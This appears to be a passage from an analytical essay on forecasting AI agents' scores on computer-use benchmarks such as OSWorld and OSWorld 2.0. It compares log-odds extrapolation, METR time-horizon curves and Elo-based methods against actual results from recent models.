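The same overreaction is easy to produce with arithmetic. The simplest extrapolation takes the last two scores in log-odds, draws a line through them and reads off its value on a later date. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the inputs are Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, released 87 days apart, and the target date is another 130 days on. Since 130 is about 1.5 times 87, the forecast in log-odds is

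L₃ = L₂ + 1.5 · (L₂ − L₁) = 2.5 · L₂ − 1.5 · L₁

The formula gives 50%, but the model scored 62.9%. The method is also fragile, because the formula multiplies any error in Sonnet 4's log-odds by 2.5.

A straight line fits any two data points, so two points can't show whether the trend is straight or how far scores usually stray from it. A 12-point miss shows that the pace of the previous three months didn't continue, but a forecaster would need a longer record to call it a break in the trend.

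The Claude series now has five scores, so the method can be tested three times. The alternative in the table fits a line to all earlier scores instead of just the last two.

| Model | Forecast from the last two scores | Forecast from all earlier scores | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 77% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 85% | 83.4% |

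The two-point forecast missed the summer's fast gains, then projected them forward and overshot by nine points. Fitting a line to all the scores roughly halved that error, and in the last row that line was less than two points off. Three forecasts are a small test, and these had the advantage of known release dates. A real forecaster would have to predict when the next model would come out as well as how good it would be.

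Log-odds extrapolations also become less reliable at high scores. The trend line approaches 100%, but Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks. If some of those are impossible to pass, scores will level off while the line keeps rising. People have guessed both too high and too low about where this happens. Participants in the AI Digest survey expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was 80.9%. In 2025 some commentators thought OSWorld's dependence on changing websites might stall scores at around 70%, but Claude Fable 5 has since scored 86.0%.

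### Using the length of the task

A line through OSWorld scores says nothing about harder tests. METR's time horizons offer a way to carry a forecast from one test to another. The method assumes that an agent's chance of success depends on how long a task takes a person, t, according to an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h doubles at regular intervals, a forecaster can work out when agents will succeed half the time on tasks of any given length.

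On software tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that h had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth on other kinds of work, but from very different starting levels.

Computer use started from a low time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI systems complete about half the time. *Where's my ten minute AGI* made this point when the best systems passed a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks. Those tasks took people a median of 112 seconds, so the horizon was below two minutes, while on METR's software tasks it was already around an hour. A forecaster who relied on the software horizon would have wrongly concluded that OSWorld was nearly solved.

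*OSWorld* and *OSWorld 2.0* together allow a rough estimate of the growth since then. Claude's score on the short tasks crossed 50% around July 2025, which puts the horizon at about two minutes. A year later, Opus 5 passed 83.4% of the short tasks and, in one result, 31.4% of the long ones, which have a median length of 96 minutes. A curve through both scores has b = 0.62 and gives a horizon of 27 minutes. Opus 5 also scored 44.3% on what was probably a later version of the long test, and using that score instead gives a horizon of 59 minutes. These two estimates imply a doubling time between 77 and 100 days, similar to the recent pace in software.

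The match may be a coincidence. The two tests differ in more than length. By the same calculation, Opus 4.7 should have finished at least 28% of the long test's tasks under 45 minutes, but it finished between 20% and 24%. The long tasks are evidently harder than their length suggests, so agents would do better on plain tasks of the same duration.

Still, the method produces a testable forecast. If the horizon was 27 minutes in July 2026 and doubles every 89 days, it will reach 96 minutes in early January 2027, and a single model will then finish about half of the long tasks. Starting from 59 minutes moves the date to late September 2026, which appears too early because Simular's agent reached only 41.7% in October.

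### Going through general ability

Another method predicts an agent's score in two steps. First the forecaster predicts a general measure of ability from the release date. This can be a combination of many test scores, or an Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of answers. Then a second curve, fitted to existing models, turns general ability into a score on the benchmark of interest:

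E = a + b · t

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + d · E

Substituting the first line into the second again gives a straight line in log-odds over time. The advantage is that the second curve can be fitted to dozens of models, including mediocre ones, whereas a direct extrapolation uses only the few that set records. Researchers backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models, then used the route through Elo ratings to forecast agents' scores in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. They didn't forecast scores on any test of graphical interfaces.

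On OSWorld, the second step would have failed in 2025, because interface training let agents built on much weaker general models outscore o3. The method should work better now that most leading developers include interface training, so general ability accounts for more of the difference between models. It would fail again on the next test of a skill that only some developers have trained their models for.

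### Why a score is harder to predict than a loss

Developers can forecast a large model's loss quite closely from small training runs. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the right answer, but whether an agent clicks the right button also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong buttons.

Suppose a screen has 15 buttons and a model clicks the one to which it gives the highest probability. A small model gives the right button 30% and each of the others 5%, so it clicks correctly. A larger model gives the right button 40%, but it gives 45% to a similar-looking button because it has learned that such a button often does this job in other programs. The larger model has a lower loss on this click, 0.92 compared with 1.20, but it clicks the wrong button.

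Forecasting the score also requires predicting how probability will move among the wrong answers to every question. Some of this movement averages out over many questions, but less does when a test has a few hundred tasks and each depends on a chain of clicks.

### Signs of life in a low score

The most important forecasts are about tests on which agents still score close to zero. Scores that stay near zero look the same whether success is one year away or ten. Researchers have proposed two ways to detect progress that these scores don't show.

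The first method is to fine-tune weaker models on the task, which brings out the ability in models too small to show it otherwise. Researchers can repeat this with less and less training data, track how the model size at which the ability appears increases, and extrapolate to models that have not been fine-tuned on the task.

Nobody ran this experiment on OSWorld in advance, but the official results contain something close to it. In July 2025, the larger versions of Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5-VL scored 5% or less, while OpenCUA's fine-tuned versions scored between 35% and 45%. Three months later, Alibaba's next general model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, scored 41.6% without outside fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions' scores were a rough forecast of how well general models would do once their developers took up interface training, but not of when that would happen.

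The second way is to split the test by difficulty. On multiple-choice questions, models sometimes get worse at the hard questions for a while as they get larger, because they learn a tempting wrong answer before they learn the right one. If they are improving on the easy questions at the same time, the average stays flat until scores on the hard ones start to rise. Plotting the groups separately shows both trends.

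Desktop tasks aren't multiple choice, so splitting them by the skill they need is more useful. Working alone, o3 did far better on operating system tasks, where an agent can often type a command instead of clicking, than on office tasks. A forecaster who saw that breakdown in the spring of 2025 could have guessed that o3 planned well but had trouble clicking accurately, and that its score would rise sharply once someone fixed the clicking.

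### Questions for the next benchmark

That suggests that a forecast for any interface benchmark with low scores should start by asking which skill the agents lack and whether another system already has it. If one does, agents can gain the skill in a single release. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents lose track of facts they found earlier and put little effort into repairing mistakes. Better scaffolds help, but developers have no equivalent of a small clicking model to plug in and fix these problems, so a gain as abrupt as o3's seems less likely there.

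The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists partial scores alongside full completion rates. For nearly every agent with a partial score above 40%, the full completion rate has been 30 to 37 percentage points lower. If that gap holds for GPT-6 Astra, its partial score of 72.6% would mean that it finishes between 36% and 43% of the tasks.

The gap between partial scores and full completion must close as partial scores approach 100%, because an agent that meets every checkpoint has also finished every task. Opus 5's best result is a partial score of about 78% with 44% of tasks complete, so reaching 100% would add about 22 points to the partial score and 56 to full completion. If partial scores keep climbing at a steady rate, the rise in full completion will speed up, and the press will report a jump that needs no new ability to explain it. Partial scores could also stall at 85% or 90% because the remaining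 checkpoints are faulty or the hardest parts of the tasks are hard to train for. Full completion would then level off well short of 100%.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to predict this year's benchmark scores. The disputes over 2025 show that a forecasting question about computer use should specify in advance the task version, the step budget, the number of attempts and whether scaffolded agents count.

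The last question is whether developers have environments in which agents can practise the tasks. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of tasks with automatic checkers, and where those exist, a single training run may raise a low score substantially. They existed for short desktop tasks by the summer of 2025, but the public had little warning because Lai's group and ByteDance published their accounts only weeks before Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared. For work that takes hours, a large collection of long tasks that a program can both generate and grade would be a sign that a jump may be coming. If a company builds such a collection and keeps it private, outsiders will probably learn of it only when the company reports a higher score.
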